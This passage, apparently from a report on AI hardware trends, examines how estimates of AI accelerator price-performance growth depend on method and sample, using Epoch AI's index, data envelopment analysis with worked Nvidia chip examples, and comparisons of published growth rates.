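The number format also matters, because the index rates the GB300 by its 4-bit performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that supplies the index's unit figures, instead counts H100-equivalents in dense 8-bit operations. In January 2026 it rated the B200 and B300 equally, at 2.53 H100s each. Epoch AI prices the B300 at $43,000 and the B200 at $37,000, so a dollar spent on the B300 buys 14% less 8-bit performance than a dollar spent on the B200.

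Refitting the line with each of these changes gives the following rates.

| Version of the index | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| As published | 49% |
| Without the H20 | 51% |
| Without the TPU v6e and Trainium2 | 40% |
| GB300 rated at 8 bits | 40% |
| Without the TPU v6e and Trainium2, and GB300 rated at 8 bits | 30% |

The H20 barely changes the fitted rate because it depressed the index mainly in the middle of the series. The other changes have much larger effects and together lower the rate to below the published interval. That interval reflects how the quarters scatter around the line, not how Epoch AI chose to measure performance and price. For a developer who buys Nvidia chips and computes in 8 bits, 30% seems a better guide than 49%, but Google has good reason to keep its own chips in the calculation.

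### What the index leaves out

The index measures how much rated performance the average dollar bought, rather than tracking the best chip available. At the end of 2025, the TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the average performance per dollar, but outside customers could not buy one.

The index tracks new purchases, not all the chips already in data centres. Averaged over all spending from 2023 to 2025, a dollar bought 1.61 on the same scale, a level that new purchases had reached by the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia generation and its predecessors usually account for more than half of the cumulative computing power of Nvidia chips until about four years after that generation's introduction. The index also counts chips when companies sell or deliver them, which can be months before they are put into use, and it relies on peak specifications, so it does not measure how much useful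 work the chips do.

The index uses a single price for most chips, so it misses later discounts and increases. In August, the newsletter The Signal (2026) relayed a report that server makers expected Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems to cost roughly 17% more. If the price of the GB200 and GB300 had risen by that much in the last quarter of 2025 and buyers had taken the same number of chips, the average dollar would have bought 12% less, but an index with fixed prices would have shown no change.

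Most of the unit sales estimates have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. If the model undercounts Blackwell GPUs, it probably also understates how far spending had shifted to the newer chips. Errors in the counts of less popular chips affect the index less. Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 total from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, but restoring the earlier count for the third quarter of 2025 would raise that quarter's index by only about 2%.

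Nvidia's fiscal quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, in January, April, July and October. Epoch AI spreads sales evenly within each reporting period to convert them to calendar quarters, which makes it harder to tell when buyers switched from one chip generation to the next.

Epoch AI's dashboard still gave an estimate of 49% a year on 5 November, unchanged since August 2026, although the sales data had changed. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom was shipping about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, which together had the computing power of two million H100s. More TPUs would raise the index if Epoch AI continued to value them at Google's procurement cost. However, it plans to switch to the average price paid by all customers once it counts sales outside Google, and that could lower the index even if the chips themselves stayed the same.

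## Measuring a frontier with data envelopment analysis

Each growth rate discussed so far divides one measure of performance by one resource, so it leaves out other things that buyers care about. In 2022, for example, Nvidia's H100 offered far more FP16 arithmetic per watt than the A100 but slightly less memory bandwidth per watt. A single ratio does not show this trade-off. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) compares chips on several measures at once, and the analyst does not have to choose weights for them beforehand. An extension called TFDEA measures how fast the best chips improve and uses that rate to predict when a chip with given specifications will appear.

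### Why one ratio is not enough

Whether the A100 or the H100 is more efficient depends on the workload. If a workload performs I operations for each byte it reads from memory, the most work that a chip can do per watt is the smaller of

peak performance per watt and I × memory bandwidth per watt.

At 100 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the A100 does 0.51 TFLOP/s per watt against 0.48 for the H100. At 500 operations per byte, arithmetic speed is the limit, and the H100 does 1.41 TFLOP/s per watt against 0.78 for the A100. The H100 becomes the more efficient chip above about 163 operations per byte.

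Other designs make the trade-off more extreme. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop processor, has 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth and roughly 65 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, or 12.6 GB/s for each TFLOP/s, compared with 3.4 for the H100. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that every data-centre GPU has too much arithmetic for its memory bandwidth when it generates text for only a few users, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle. Memory capacity also matters, because a chip can't run a model that doesn't fit in its memory.

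If an analyst adds the measures together with fixed weights, the ranking depends on the weights. The A100 has the higher total per watt if one TFLOP/s counts for less than 0.49 GB/s, and the H100 has the higher total if it counts for more. No choice of weights is neutral, and weights that are reasonable for 2017 might be wrong for 2026.

Older methods for measuring a technological frontier had a similar problem. *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Lim and Anderson, 2016) describes two of them. One, from 1973, used regression to fit a flat surface to the data, which implies the same exchange rate everywhere. A later one assumed that the frontier was an ellipsoid. DEA instead derives the shape of the frontier from the products.

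### The linear program

Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced DEA in 1978. Researchers have since used it to compare schools, banks, hospitals and much else. DEA treats each item as something that turns inputs into outputs. For a chip, the inputs might be power and price, and the outputs might be arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth.

In its output-oriented form, DEA asks how much more of every output a mix of existing chips could provide on the same inputs. For a chip o with inputs xᵢₒ and outputs yᵣₒ, the program is:

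maximise φ, subject to

Σ λⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢₒ for each input i,

Σ λⱼ yᵣⱼ ≥ φ yᵣₒ for each output r,

λⱼ ≥ 0 for each chip j.

The unknowns are φ and the λs, where λⱼ is the number of units of chip j in the mix. The input constraints require the mix to use no more power, or any other input, than chip o does. The output constraints require the mix to deliver at least φ times as much of each output as chip o does. Because the same φ applies to every output, a mix with ten times the arithmetic but the same bandwidth would have a φ of only 1. The last constraint rules out negative quantities of a chip.

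A score of φ = 1 means that no mix improves every output, so the chip is on the frontier. A score of 1.5 means that some mix provides at least 50% more of every output. A chip can also score 1 when a mix matches it on one output and beats it on another. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano, 2022) describes a further program that detects such cases by holding φ fixed and finding any remaining improvements, called slacks.

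This version assumes constant returns to scale, which means that half a chip would use half the power and deliver half the output. That is absurd for one chip but reasonable for a data centre with thousands, since an operator with a fixed power supply can choose how many to install. Variable returns to scale add one more constraint:

Σ λⱼ = 1.

The mix must then add up to exactly one chip. It can average an A100 and an H100, but it can't be three-quarters of an A100 alone. This constraint suits the question of which single chip is best for a given power limit.

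DEA also assumes free disposability and convexity, which *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, lists among the method's foundations. Free disposability means that a designer could always have delivered less output from the same inputs. Convexity means that averages of existing products are also possible. Convexity holds for a data centre if it can divide its work between different kinds of chip, but may fail for a job that has to run on one kind.

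The linear program in DEA has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual finds the weights on inputs and outputs that give a chip its best possible score relative to all the others. A chip is therefore inefficient only if, under every choice of weights, at least one other chip scores higher.

### Scoring the chips by hand

With power as the only input and constant returns to scale, one can work with each chip's outputs per watt. The table lists these for four of the Nvidia chips whose specifications appeared earlier.

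| Chip | Year | FP16 TFLOP/s per watt | GB/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.417 | 3.00 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.780 | 5.10 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.413 | 4.79 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.250 | 8.00 |

In 2022 the frontier consisted of the A100, the H100 and mixes of the two. Splitting power equally between them would provide 1.10 TFLOP/s and 4.94 GB/s per watt. A chip with 1.0 TFLOP/s and 4.8 GB/s per watt would have been inefficient because this mix beats it on both measures, even though neither the A100 nor the H100 does so alone.

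The V100 uses 300 watts, enough to power 0.75 of an A100. That fraction of an A100 provides 234 TFLOP/s and 1,529 GB/s, while the V100 provides 125 TFLOP/s and 900 GB/s. Throughput is higher by a factor of 1.87 and bandwidth by a factor of 1.70. The score is the smaller factor, so φ = 1.70. Shifting some power to H100s would reduce bandwidth, the output that limits the score. At φ = 1.70 the mix has to provide only 212 TFLOP/s, which leaves a slack of about 22 TFLOP/s.

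In the dual, DEA puts all of the output weight on bandwidth, the V100's best feature, so the chip's slower arithmetic does not lower its score.

With variable returns, the V100 would instead score 1, because no average of an A100 and an H100 uses as little as 300 watts. All three chips would be on the 2022 frontier, each as the best chip of its size. The rest of the example uses constant returns, which suit a developer who has a fixed amount of power and can buy any number of chips.

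### From a frontier to a forecast date

TFDEA, short for technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis, dates from a 2001 conference paper. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, set out the procedure, which works as follows for chips:

1. Pick a frontier date and score every chip released by then. Find the chips that scored 1 when they came out but score more than 1 now. Newer products have overtaken them.
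2. For each overtaken chip, find the effective date of the mix that beats it. This is the average release date of the chips in the mix, t_eff = Σ λⱼtⱼ / Σ λⱼ.
3. Convert the chip's score into a yearly rate of change, γ = φ^(1 / (t_eff − t)), where t is the chip's own release date. Average the rates of all overtaken chips.
4. Score the future chip against the frontier, leaving it out of the mix. The result is its super-efficiency, φ_SE, which is below 1 if the chip is ahead of the frontier.
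5. Calculate the forecast date as t_eff + ln(1 / φ_SE) / ln γ, with the average γ and the effective date of the future chip's own benchmark mix.

An analyst in 2022 who knew the specifications of the B200 could have applied this to the three chips then on sale. The V100 is the only overtaken chip. Its benchmark is the A100, so the effective date is 2020, and

γ = 1.70^(1 / 3) ≈ 1.193,

or 19% a year.

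The B200 uses 1,000 watts. The best mix gives 93 watts to A100s and 907 to H100s, which provides 1,354 TFLOP/s and 4,815 GB/s. Both are 60.2% of what the B200 offers, so φ_SE = 0.602, and the B200 is ahead of the frontier by a factor of 1 / 0.602 ≈ 1.66. In units of chips, the mix is 0.23 of an A100 and 1.30 H100s, with an effective date of 2021.7. At 19% a year, a 1.66-fold gain takes 2.9 years:

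2021.7 + ln 1.66 / ln 1.193 ≈ 2024.6.

The chip table gives the B200's year as 2024. Since it records only whole years, an error of half a year means little.

Removing bandwidth from the outputs changes both the rate and the date. The H100 is then the whole frontier, and the A100 becomes an overtaken chip with a score of 1.81. Its rate is 1.81^(1/2) ≈ 1.346. The V100's score rises to 3.39 over five years, a rate of 1.277. The average is 1.311, and the B200's lead over the H100 is 1.59, so

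2022 + ln 1.59 / ln 1.311 ≈ 2023.7.

| Outputs | Rate of change | B200's lead | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 and bandwidth | 19% a year | 1.66× | 2024.6 |
| FP16 only | 31% a year | 1.59× | 2023.7 |

The forecast moves by ten months, which is a long time in an industry where new generations have come every two or three years. The rate changes by 12 percentage points. Over ten years, the two rates would compound to gains of 5.9-fold and 15-fold.

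With both outputs, the 19% rate is the growth in memory bandwidth per watt from the V100 to the A100. FP16 performance and the H100 had no influence on it. Adding the P100 of 2016 hardly changes the average, because its stronger output is also bandwidth and it yields a rate of 20% a year. With FP16 performance as the only output, adding the P100 raises the average from 31% to 42%, because the average then reflects the introduction of matrix units.

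Updating the forecast to include the B200 lowers the estimated rate of progress, even though the chip came out slightly ahead of the forecast. The B200 beats every earlier chip on both measures, so after its release all three are overtaken. The V100's rate becomes 15% a year, the A100's 12% and the H100's 26%, for an average of 18%.

The reason is that bandwidth per watt did not improve between 2020 and 2022. The calculation for 2022 did not reflect this because it still compared the V100 with the A100, with an effective date of 2020. TFDEA does not count the time a part of the frontier stands still until a new product replaces it.

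### The record on computing hardware

No published study appears to have applied DEA or TFDEA to AI accelerators. The nearest AI studies compare models or the organisations that use them. For instance, *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) scores language models on their benchmark performance relative to the energy and water they use and the carbon they emit. Evidence about hardware forecasts therefore has to come from older computing products.

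Microprocessors were an early test case. In *Further Examination of Moore's Law with Data Envelopment Analysis*, Anderson, Färe and colleagues (2002) argued that transistor count captures only one aspect of a processor. Their model treated power consumption as an input, dropped an earlier assumption that every product is state of the art at release, and introduced the weighted average for the effective date. Later work extended the comparison to six characteristics.

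By 2013 processors had changed enough that their rate of change needed a new estimate. Durairajan, Prado and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting Microprocessor Technology in the Multicore Era Using TFDEA*, recalculated it with data that included multicore chips, which put several processors on one die. They considered the new rate a better basis for forecasts because it reflected recent designs.

The best-known forecast concerns exascale supercomputers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development* (Lim, Anderson and Shott, 2014) used TFDEA to compare three routes to exascale. Multicore machines use conventional processors, manycore machines use chips with many simpler cores, and hybrid machines combine conventional processors with accelerators such as GPUs. The paper forecast that hybrid or manycore machines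 could reach exascale between early 2021 and late 2022, but that multicore machines would not reach it in that period.

The fastest supercomputer on the June 2013 list from TOP500 (2013) was China's Tianhe-2, which ran at 33.9 petaflops (33.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) on 17.8 megawatts. An exascale machine, about 30 times faster, would have needed 526 megawatts at that efficiency, so designers had to improve energy efficiency as well as speed.

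Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first machine to pass an exaflop on the TOP500's benchmark. It reached 1.102 exaflops on the June 2022 list, according to *What is an exaflop?*. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) describes it as pairing AMD processors with AMD's MI250X GPUs, which makes it a hybrid. The forecast was right about the period and about one of the two routes it favoured. If the early end of the window was meant for hybrids, Frontier arrived more than a year later than forecast.

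Simple extrapolation did much worse. The record doubled every year between the first petaflop machine, on the June 2008 list, and Tianhe-2 five years later, growing about 34-fold. At that rate, exascale would have arrived in 2018, and analysts who extended the TOP500's long-term trends in 2007 and 2008 expected it by then. Between Tianhe-2 and Frontier, the record grew by only 47% a year.

TFDEA's forecast was about four years closer than the trend line's, a real success for a forecast made some eight years ahead. But this was a single event, and its date depended partly on when governments were willing to pay for such a machine. Accelerators are released far more often and for commercial reasons, so good forecasts of their release dates would be stronger evidence for the method.

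Inman and colleagues ran a test with more outcomes, though on fighter jets. They estimated the rate of change from 19 American aircraft that first flew between 1944 and 1959, then used the specifications of seven later ones to predict when they first flew. Every aircraft had an input of 1, and the outputs were top speed, reliability, payload and missile range. TFDEA's predictions were off by 3.7 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for a regression on the same four characteristics.

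Seven aircraft are too few to settle which method is better, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of significance levels. TFDEA's largest error was to date the F-5E to 1978, seven years after its first flight. The aircraft looked very advanced on the four measures, but its designers had sacrificed range, which was not measured. A forecast for AI chips would be wrong in the same way if a vendor gained FP16 performance by giving up an unmeasured quality such as memory capacity.

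### Weaknesses and repairs

A handful of products determines the frontier, so one wrong or unusual specification can greatly change the results. If the A100's bandwidth were 10% lower, the H100 would beat it on both measures and become the only chip on the 2022 frontier. The rates for the V100 and A100 would be 9.8% and 2.1% a year, averaging 6.0%, and the forecast date for the B200 would move from 2024.6 to about 2030.9. Official specifications do vary by this much, as the H100's announced and final bandwidths did.

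Unusual products can have the same effect in large datasets. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) applied DEA to 318 language models, with price as the input and a quality score as the output. Two very cheap models from the company Liquid, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens, formed the entire frontier. The average efficiency of all the models was only 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this score mostly measures their distance from two unusual products.

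Order-m analysis reduces the problem by comparing a product with m others drawn at random, rather than with all of them, and averaging its scores over many draws. If m were 30 in a dataset like Du's, about 83% of the draws would contain neither of the two Liquid models, because (316 / 318)³⁰ ≈ 0.83. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) uses this method to score how efficiently 39 organisations use AI models. The method needs a reasonably large sample, and four chip generations are not enough.

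**Extreme weights.** A chip can reach the frontier by being excellent at one thing and poor at everything else. In the example, arithmetic has zero weight in the V100's score. For the B200, the frontier between the A100 and the H100 implies that one TFLOP/s is worth 0.49 GB/s, so 88% of the B200's weighted output comes from bandwidth. These weights affect the forecast even though the analyst didn't choose them.

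Lim and Anderson (2013), in *Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, let the analyst limit the weights and tested the effect on forecasts for liquid crystal displays. These limits bring back some of the judgement that DEA was meant to avoid, though a range for a weight is easier to defend than a single value. *How Hungry is AI?* instead uses cross-efficiency, which scores each model with its own most favourable weights and with those of every other model.

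Adding more measures makes the problem worse, because each extra input or output adds a constraint to the linear program and can only move a score closer to 1 or leave it unchanged. With enough measures, almost every chip is the best at something. The A100 scored 1.81 on FP16 alone, but counting bandwidth as well was enough to put it on the 2022 frontier.

**Infeasible scores.** Under variable returns, some future chips have no score. If a new chip used 250 watts, no average of the V100, A100 and H100 would stay within its power budget, so the program would have no solution. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (Lim, 2018) fixes this with a modified program that gives the same answer as the original whenever the original has one. The problem does not arise in the chip example under constant returns, because the mix can shrink to any size.

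**Multiple solutions.** Different mixes sometimes give the same score but have different effective dates. If Nvidia had released an exact copy of the A100 in 2022, the V100 would still score 1.70, but the software could use either version as its benchmark. The rate would be 19% a year with an effective date of 2020 and 11% with one of 2022. Inman and colleagues warn that this problem made two of their seven jet forecasts, including the one for the F-5E, non-unique.

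Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, found that when several solutions tied for the optimum, forecasts could vary with the software used to calculate them. They added a second objective to choose among the tied solutions and asked researchers to state which objective they used. For chips, researchers could always choose the earliest of the tied benchmarks, which would date a rebranded product by its original design.

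DEA treats every specification as exact and every frontier product as the best possible, so its scores have no margin of error. The usual way to estimate one is bootstrapping. *A Benchmarking Index to Compare High-Performing Computing Systems* (lo Storto and Capano, 2016) applied it to 500 supercomputers, with power and the number of processor cores as inputs and speed as the output. Nine machines were fully efficient under variable returns to scale and three under constant returns.

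The bootstrap lowered the average efficiency under variable returns from 31.7% to 27.7%, and the best machine's score from 100% to 86%. Raw DEA scores are too high because the best machines in a sample are rarely the best that engineers could have built. This bias affects a growth rate only if it changes over time, which it might if there are many chips in some years and only one or two in others. *Technology Forecasting using Data Envelopment Analysis in Stata* (Lee and Lee, 2019) still listed statistical inference among the method's open challenges.

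### Other ways to follow the best chips

Stochastic frontier analysis combines a frontier with an ordinary statistical model. For a single output such as FP16 performance per watt, it could take the form

ln Y = α + βt + v − u,

where v is random noise and u, which is never negative, is the distance below the frontier. A chip slightly above the line need not redefine the frontier, since the model can attribute the difference to noise. The method also gives standard errors. In return, the analyst has to assume a shape for the frontier and a probability distribution for u.

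The method may add little to forecasts. If the typical distance below the frontier stays the same, the frontier is parallel to the ordinary regression line, so both have the same growth rate. The rates differ only if the best chips are pulling away from the others or losing their lead. *Estimating Technological Change Using a Stochastic Frontier Production Function Framework* (Dhawan and Gerdes, 1997) allows for such changes in a study of American firms. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Zheng, Worku and colleagues, 2024) replaces the frontier's fixed shape with flexible curves and removes outliers automatically.

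Quantile regression is simpler. To follow the top tenth of chips, it fits a line that weights a chip above it nine times as heavily as one the same distance below, so about 90% of the chips lie under the line. In a dataset of 102 GPUs, around ten would be above it, so a single odd specification has little influence. This method uses more of the data than a regression on the best chip of each year, such as the one by Del Sozzo and colleagues, but it handles only one output at a time. A related method, order-α, uses conditional quantiles to draw a frontier for several measures. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (2022) notes that the resulting frontier is a step function, which cannot provide a rate of trade-off between the measures.

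The Malmquist index keeps DEA but compares the frontiers of two dates directly. It splits a product's or company's change in productivity into two factors:

Malmquist index = movement towards the frontier × movement of the frontier.

Du's results show why the split is useful. Between the first and last quarters of 2024, the index for language models rose 4.1-fold, almost entirely because the frontier moved. The frontier did not move over the next year, so a forecast that projected the 2024 gains forward would have been badly wrong.

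A released chip cannot catch up with the frontier because its specifications do not change, so for chips the useful measure is the movement of the frontier. This movement is a chip's score at the later date divided by its score at the earlier date. The table applies this calculation to the four Nvidia chips, once for the V100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth and once for the H100's, which has about twice as much arithmetic per unit of bandwidth.

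| Period | Frontier growth per year, V100's balance | Frontier growth per year, H100's balance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 19% | 23% |
| 2020–2022 | 0% | 35% |
| 2022–2024 | 25% | 26% |
| 2017–2024 | 15% | 27% |

Over the seven years, a developer whose work needed the V100's balance gained a factor of 2.7 per watt, and one who needed the H100's balance gained 5.4. An average of the two would not describe either developer's gain. *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting* (Lim and Anderson, 2014) calculates a separate rate for each part of the frontier instead of a single average. In tests on six earlier applications of TFDEA, the separate rates gave more accurate forecasts.

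## How the choice of chips changes the growth rate

The frontier of the four Nvidia chips grew by 15% or 27% a year, depending on the balance of arithmetic and memory a developer needed. Published growth rates differ even more, partly because each study uses a different sample.

Epoch AI's 2022 study has the largest sample with prices, covering 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Researchers commonly used only 26 of them for machine learning. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) estimates the price-performance trend for accelerators. Baily and colleagues used data from the TechPowerUp database in their study of generative AI and productivity, which Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise. The table compares these estimates with those from earlier sections, with doubling times converted to annual rates.

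| Study | Sample | Period | Metric and method | Performance | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes | – | FP32, average annual change | 23% | 24–32% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32, regression | 35% | 33% |
| | 26 of these, used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | FP32, regression | 41% | 40% |
| | 57 of these, each the best of its month | 2006–2021 | FP32, regression | 29% | 26% |
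| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 machine-learning accelerators | 2010–2023 | FP32, regression | 35% | 39% |
| Rahman, 2024 | Over 170 accelerators | From 2016 | FP16, fitted trend | 36% | – |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading accelerators | – | Fitted trend | – | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 with matrix units, regression | 62% | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | TPP, regression on quarterly averages | – | 49% |

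Baily and colleagues' per-dollar rate is a range, 24% to 32% a year, because the summary of their results is ambiguous. It says the cost of a TFLOP/s fell 24% a year, which would mean performance per dollar rose 32%. But it also says performance grew 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which implies a rise of only 1.23 / 0.99 − 1 = 24%. The 24% fall in cost may be the sum of the 23% and the 1%.

Growth rates for performance per dollar are closer together than those for performance alone, because prices also tend to rise in samples where performance grows quickly. Prices fell by 1% a year in Baily and colleagues' data but rose by 14.8% a year among Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and this offsets much of the difference in performance growth. A forecaster with a fixed budget therefore faces a narrower range of estimates than the performance column shows, though per-dollar growth of 24% and 49% a year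 still compounds to very different totals.

### Matrix units matter more than consumer cards

Baily and colleagues counted only FP32 arithmetic on general-purpose cores, which is enough to produce a growth rate near their low 23% even without the laptop, desktop and workstation GPUs they included. According to Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data, the P100 does 10.6 TFLOP/s of this arithmetic and the B200 does 62, which is growth of 25% a year over eight years. In dense FP16 with matrix units, growth between the same two chips is 79% a year.

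Much of the gap between Rahman's 36% and Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62% comes from a similar choice, whether to combine general-purpose cores and matrix units in one series. Epoch AI keeps them separate. In its data, FP16 performance on Nvidia's general-purpose cores rose from 21 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 130 TFLOP/s on the H100, or about 36% a year. If the series instead switches to the H100's matrix units, which reach 989 TFLOP/s, the rate becomes 90% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate is lower than 90% mainly because they spread the jump over eighteen years instead of six.

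It is defensible either to pool the figures for general-purpose cores and matrix units or to fit them as separate series. Pooling tracks the fastest way each chip can do the work. Separate series keep the one-time gain from matrix units out of the trend, but they work only if the data are consistent. In Epoch AI's FP16 column, the H100's entry is for its general-purpose cores, while the B200's is for its matrix units. A trend fitted to the column as it stands would count a 17-fold rise in eighteen months as ordinary progress.

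FP32 data also suggest that including consumer cards has little effect on the growth rate by itself. In 2023, Epoch AI compared its 47 machine-learning accelerators with 1,948 general GPUs and found that performance doubled every 2.3 years in both groups, although the accelerators were faster at any given date. Performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years (26% a year) among the accelerators and every 2.7 years (29% a year) among the general GPUs. The main risk in including consumer cards is that an analyst who wants one measure for every chip will probably choose FP32, which leaves out the matrix units that AI developers use.

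Earlier estimates of the growth rate also varied. According to Epoch AI, Bergal's 2019 analysis of GPU prices found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years (17% a year) in FP32, every 3.0 years (26% a year) in FP16, and every 1.8 years (47% a year) in FP16 with combined multiply-and-add operations. Epoch AI suspected that the fastest rate was unreliable because it rested on only nine data points.

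### Refitting one dataset with different chips

Comparing studies cannot isolate the effect of the choice of chips, because the studies also differ in many other ways. A cleaner test holds the measure fixed and removes chips from one dataset. Epoch AI's data list 59 entries with a 16-bit speed for their matrix units, from Google's TPU v2 in 2017 to Huawei's Ascend 920 in 2025. The next table gives log-linear fits to these entries, using the release dates and rounded speeds in the data.

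| Sample | Entries | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 59 | 33% |
| Without three consumer graphics cards | 56 | 33% |
| Nvidia data-centre chips only | 34 | 35% |
| The same, without seven export versions | 27 | 45% |
| The same, without the A40, L4 and L40 | 24 | 50% |

Changing which chips are included raises the estimated growth rate from 33% to 50%, even with the same unit of work, dates and fitting method. The choice of chips can therefore move the estimate outside the full sample's 90% interval, which is about 24% to 42%.

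Restricting the sample to Nvidia chips makes little difference to the growth rate. Removing the versions that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules changes it much more. These are seven entries: three for the A800 and one each for the H800, H20, L2 and L20. The A800 came out in late 2022 with the same arithmetic speed as the A100, 310 TFLOP/s, when the H100 already offered 990 TFLOP/s. The H20, L2 and L20 came out in late 2023 with speeds between 96 and 150 TFLOP/s.

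The A40, L4 and L40 are slower because they belong to designs that Nvidia also uses for graphics, and the L4 is also a small card. Like most of the export versions, they lower the growth rate because they appear late in this column, which begins with the V100, the chip in ten of the 59 entries. If every year had the same proportion of slow chips, they would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. One early slow card, the T4 of 2018, is missing because Epoch AI lists its 65 TFLOP/s in the other FP16 column. Adding it raises the rate for Nvidia's 34 data-centre entries from 35% to 37%.

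The narrower sample also fits its line much better, with R² rising from 0.44 for all 59 entries to 0.95 for the last 24. This doesn't make 50% the better estimate, since removing chips that lie far below a line always improves the fit. Whether to remove them should depend on what is being forecast. Someone forecasting what an American AI company can buy has good reason to leave out the H20, while someone forecasting China's computing capacity should keep it.

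Epoch AI includes a chip if developers trained a notable model on it, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if it was clearly made for machine learning. This broad rule protects against picking only successful products, but it gives a rarely used Chinese or experimental accelerator the same weight as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider this equal weighting a serious drawback and name it as one of two reasons their rates are higher.

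Adding vendors can also raise the measured growth rate. In 2017 Nvidia's best data-centre GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia's best chip improved 18-fold over that period, or 44% a year. AMD's must have improved about 103-fold, or 78% a year, largely because AMD added matrix units, which its 2017 chip lacked. The best chip from either company improved by about 46% a year, only slightly faster than Nvidia's alone. Averaging the two vendors' growth rates would overstate progress at the frontier by counting AMD's catching up.

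### Counting dies and choosing dates

Del Sozzo and colleagues, like most buyers, count the two-die B200 as one GPU. On that basis, the regression on the V100, A100, H100 and B200 gave growth of 52.5% a year in dense FP16 speed. Counting each die as a separate chip halves the B200's speed and lowers the growth rate to 40%, a drop of more than a fifth.

The whole package is the right unit for forecasting performance per server slot, though counting dies would come closer to measuring progress in chip design. The choice doesn't affect performance per watt or per dollar, as long as the performance figure and the power or price figure cover the same package. The same rule has to apply to older products. Nvidia's K10, K80, M10 and M60 boards already carried more than one die, and counting each board as a single GPU raises the early part of the trend as well as the end.

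The dates assigned to chips affect the growth rate most when the chips are close together in time. Epoch AI's hardware data list the H100 under 20 September 2022 and the B200 under 18 March 2024, the day Nvidia announced it. The B200 has 2.3 times the FP16 performance of the H100, so performance grew 73% a year between these dates. But Epoch AI's sales data show the first Blackwell purchases, of the GB200, in the last quarter of 2024. Replacing the B200's announcement date with the middle of that quarter cuts the growth rate to 46% a year.

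The effect is smaller over a longer period. Measured from the V100's release in June 2017, the same change of date lowers the estimated growth rate from about 54% to 48% a year. Using announcement dates doesn't distort the growth rate if the delay before shipping is constant, since every chip's date then shifts by the same amount. Mixing an announcement date for the newest chip with shipping dates for the others makes recent progress look too fast.

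### The first chip in the series

The choice of starting chip can affect the growth rate more than any of these choices. The table shows growth in dense FP16 performance per watt from different starting chips to the same final chip, the B200, at 2.25 TFLOP/s per watt. The last column shows the gain from five more years at the same rate.

| First chip | Year | TFLOP/s per watt | Gain up to the B200 | Growth per year | Gain in five more years |
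|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07 | 31.8× | 54% | 8.7× |
| V100 | 2017 | 0.42 | 5.4× | 27% | 3.3× |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 | 2.9× | 30% | 3.8× |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.41 | 1.6× | 26% | 3.2× |

Starting the series with the P100 gives a different growth rate because the series then includes the one-time gain from Tensor Cores. The other three starting points all give nearly the same rate, even though they cover periods of two to seven years.

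The choice of chips matters a lot to a developer with 100 megawatts for accelerators. That much power could run B200s with a combined peak of 225 exaflops in FP16. By 2029, the site's capacity would reach about 720 exaflops with growth of 26% a year, about 1,210 with the 40% trend that Rahman found for leading hardware, and about 1,950 with growth of 54%, which assumes another gain like the one from matrix units.

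### From 30% to 49%

Epoch AI's headline rate for price-performance has also changed. In 2024 it reported that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, and its dashboard now gives 49%. The two figures are based on different measures, so the increase does not by itself show that progress has sped up.

Epoch AI's earlier price-performance analysis differs from the new index in both data and method. The earlier analysis compared leading data-centre GPUs. It priced each GPU at one-eighth of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server, which included the cost of the server and its internal connections, and adjusted for inflation using a producer price index for the data industry. The new index starts in 2023, weights 24 chips by spending, leaves out the cost of the server and adjusts for inflation using consumer prices.

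The new method does not always give higher rates. Applying it to Epoch AI's quarterly data for different periods gives the following results.

| Period | Quarters | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q3 2024 | 7 | 10% |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 12 | 49% |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2025 | 8 | 83% |

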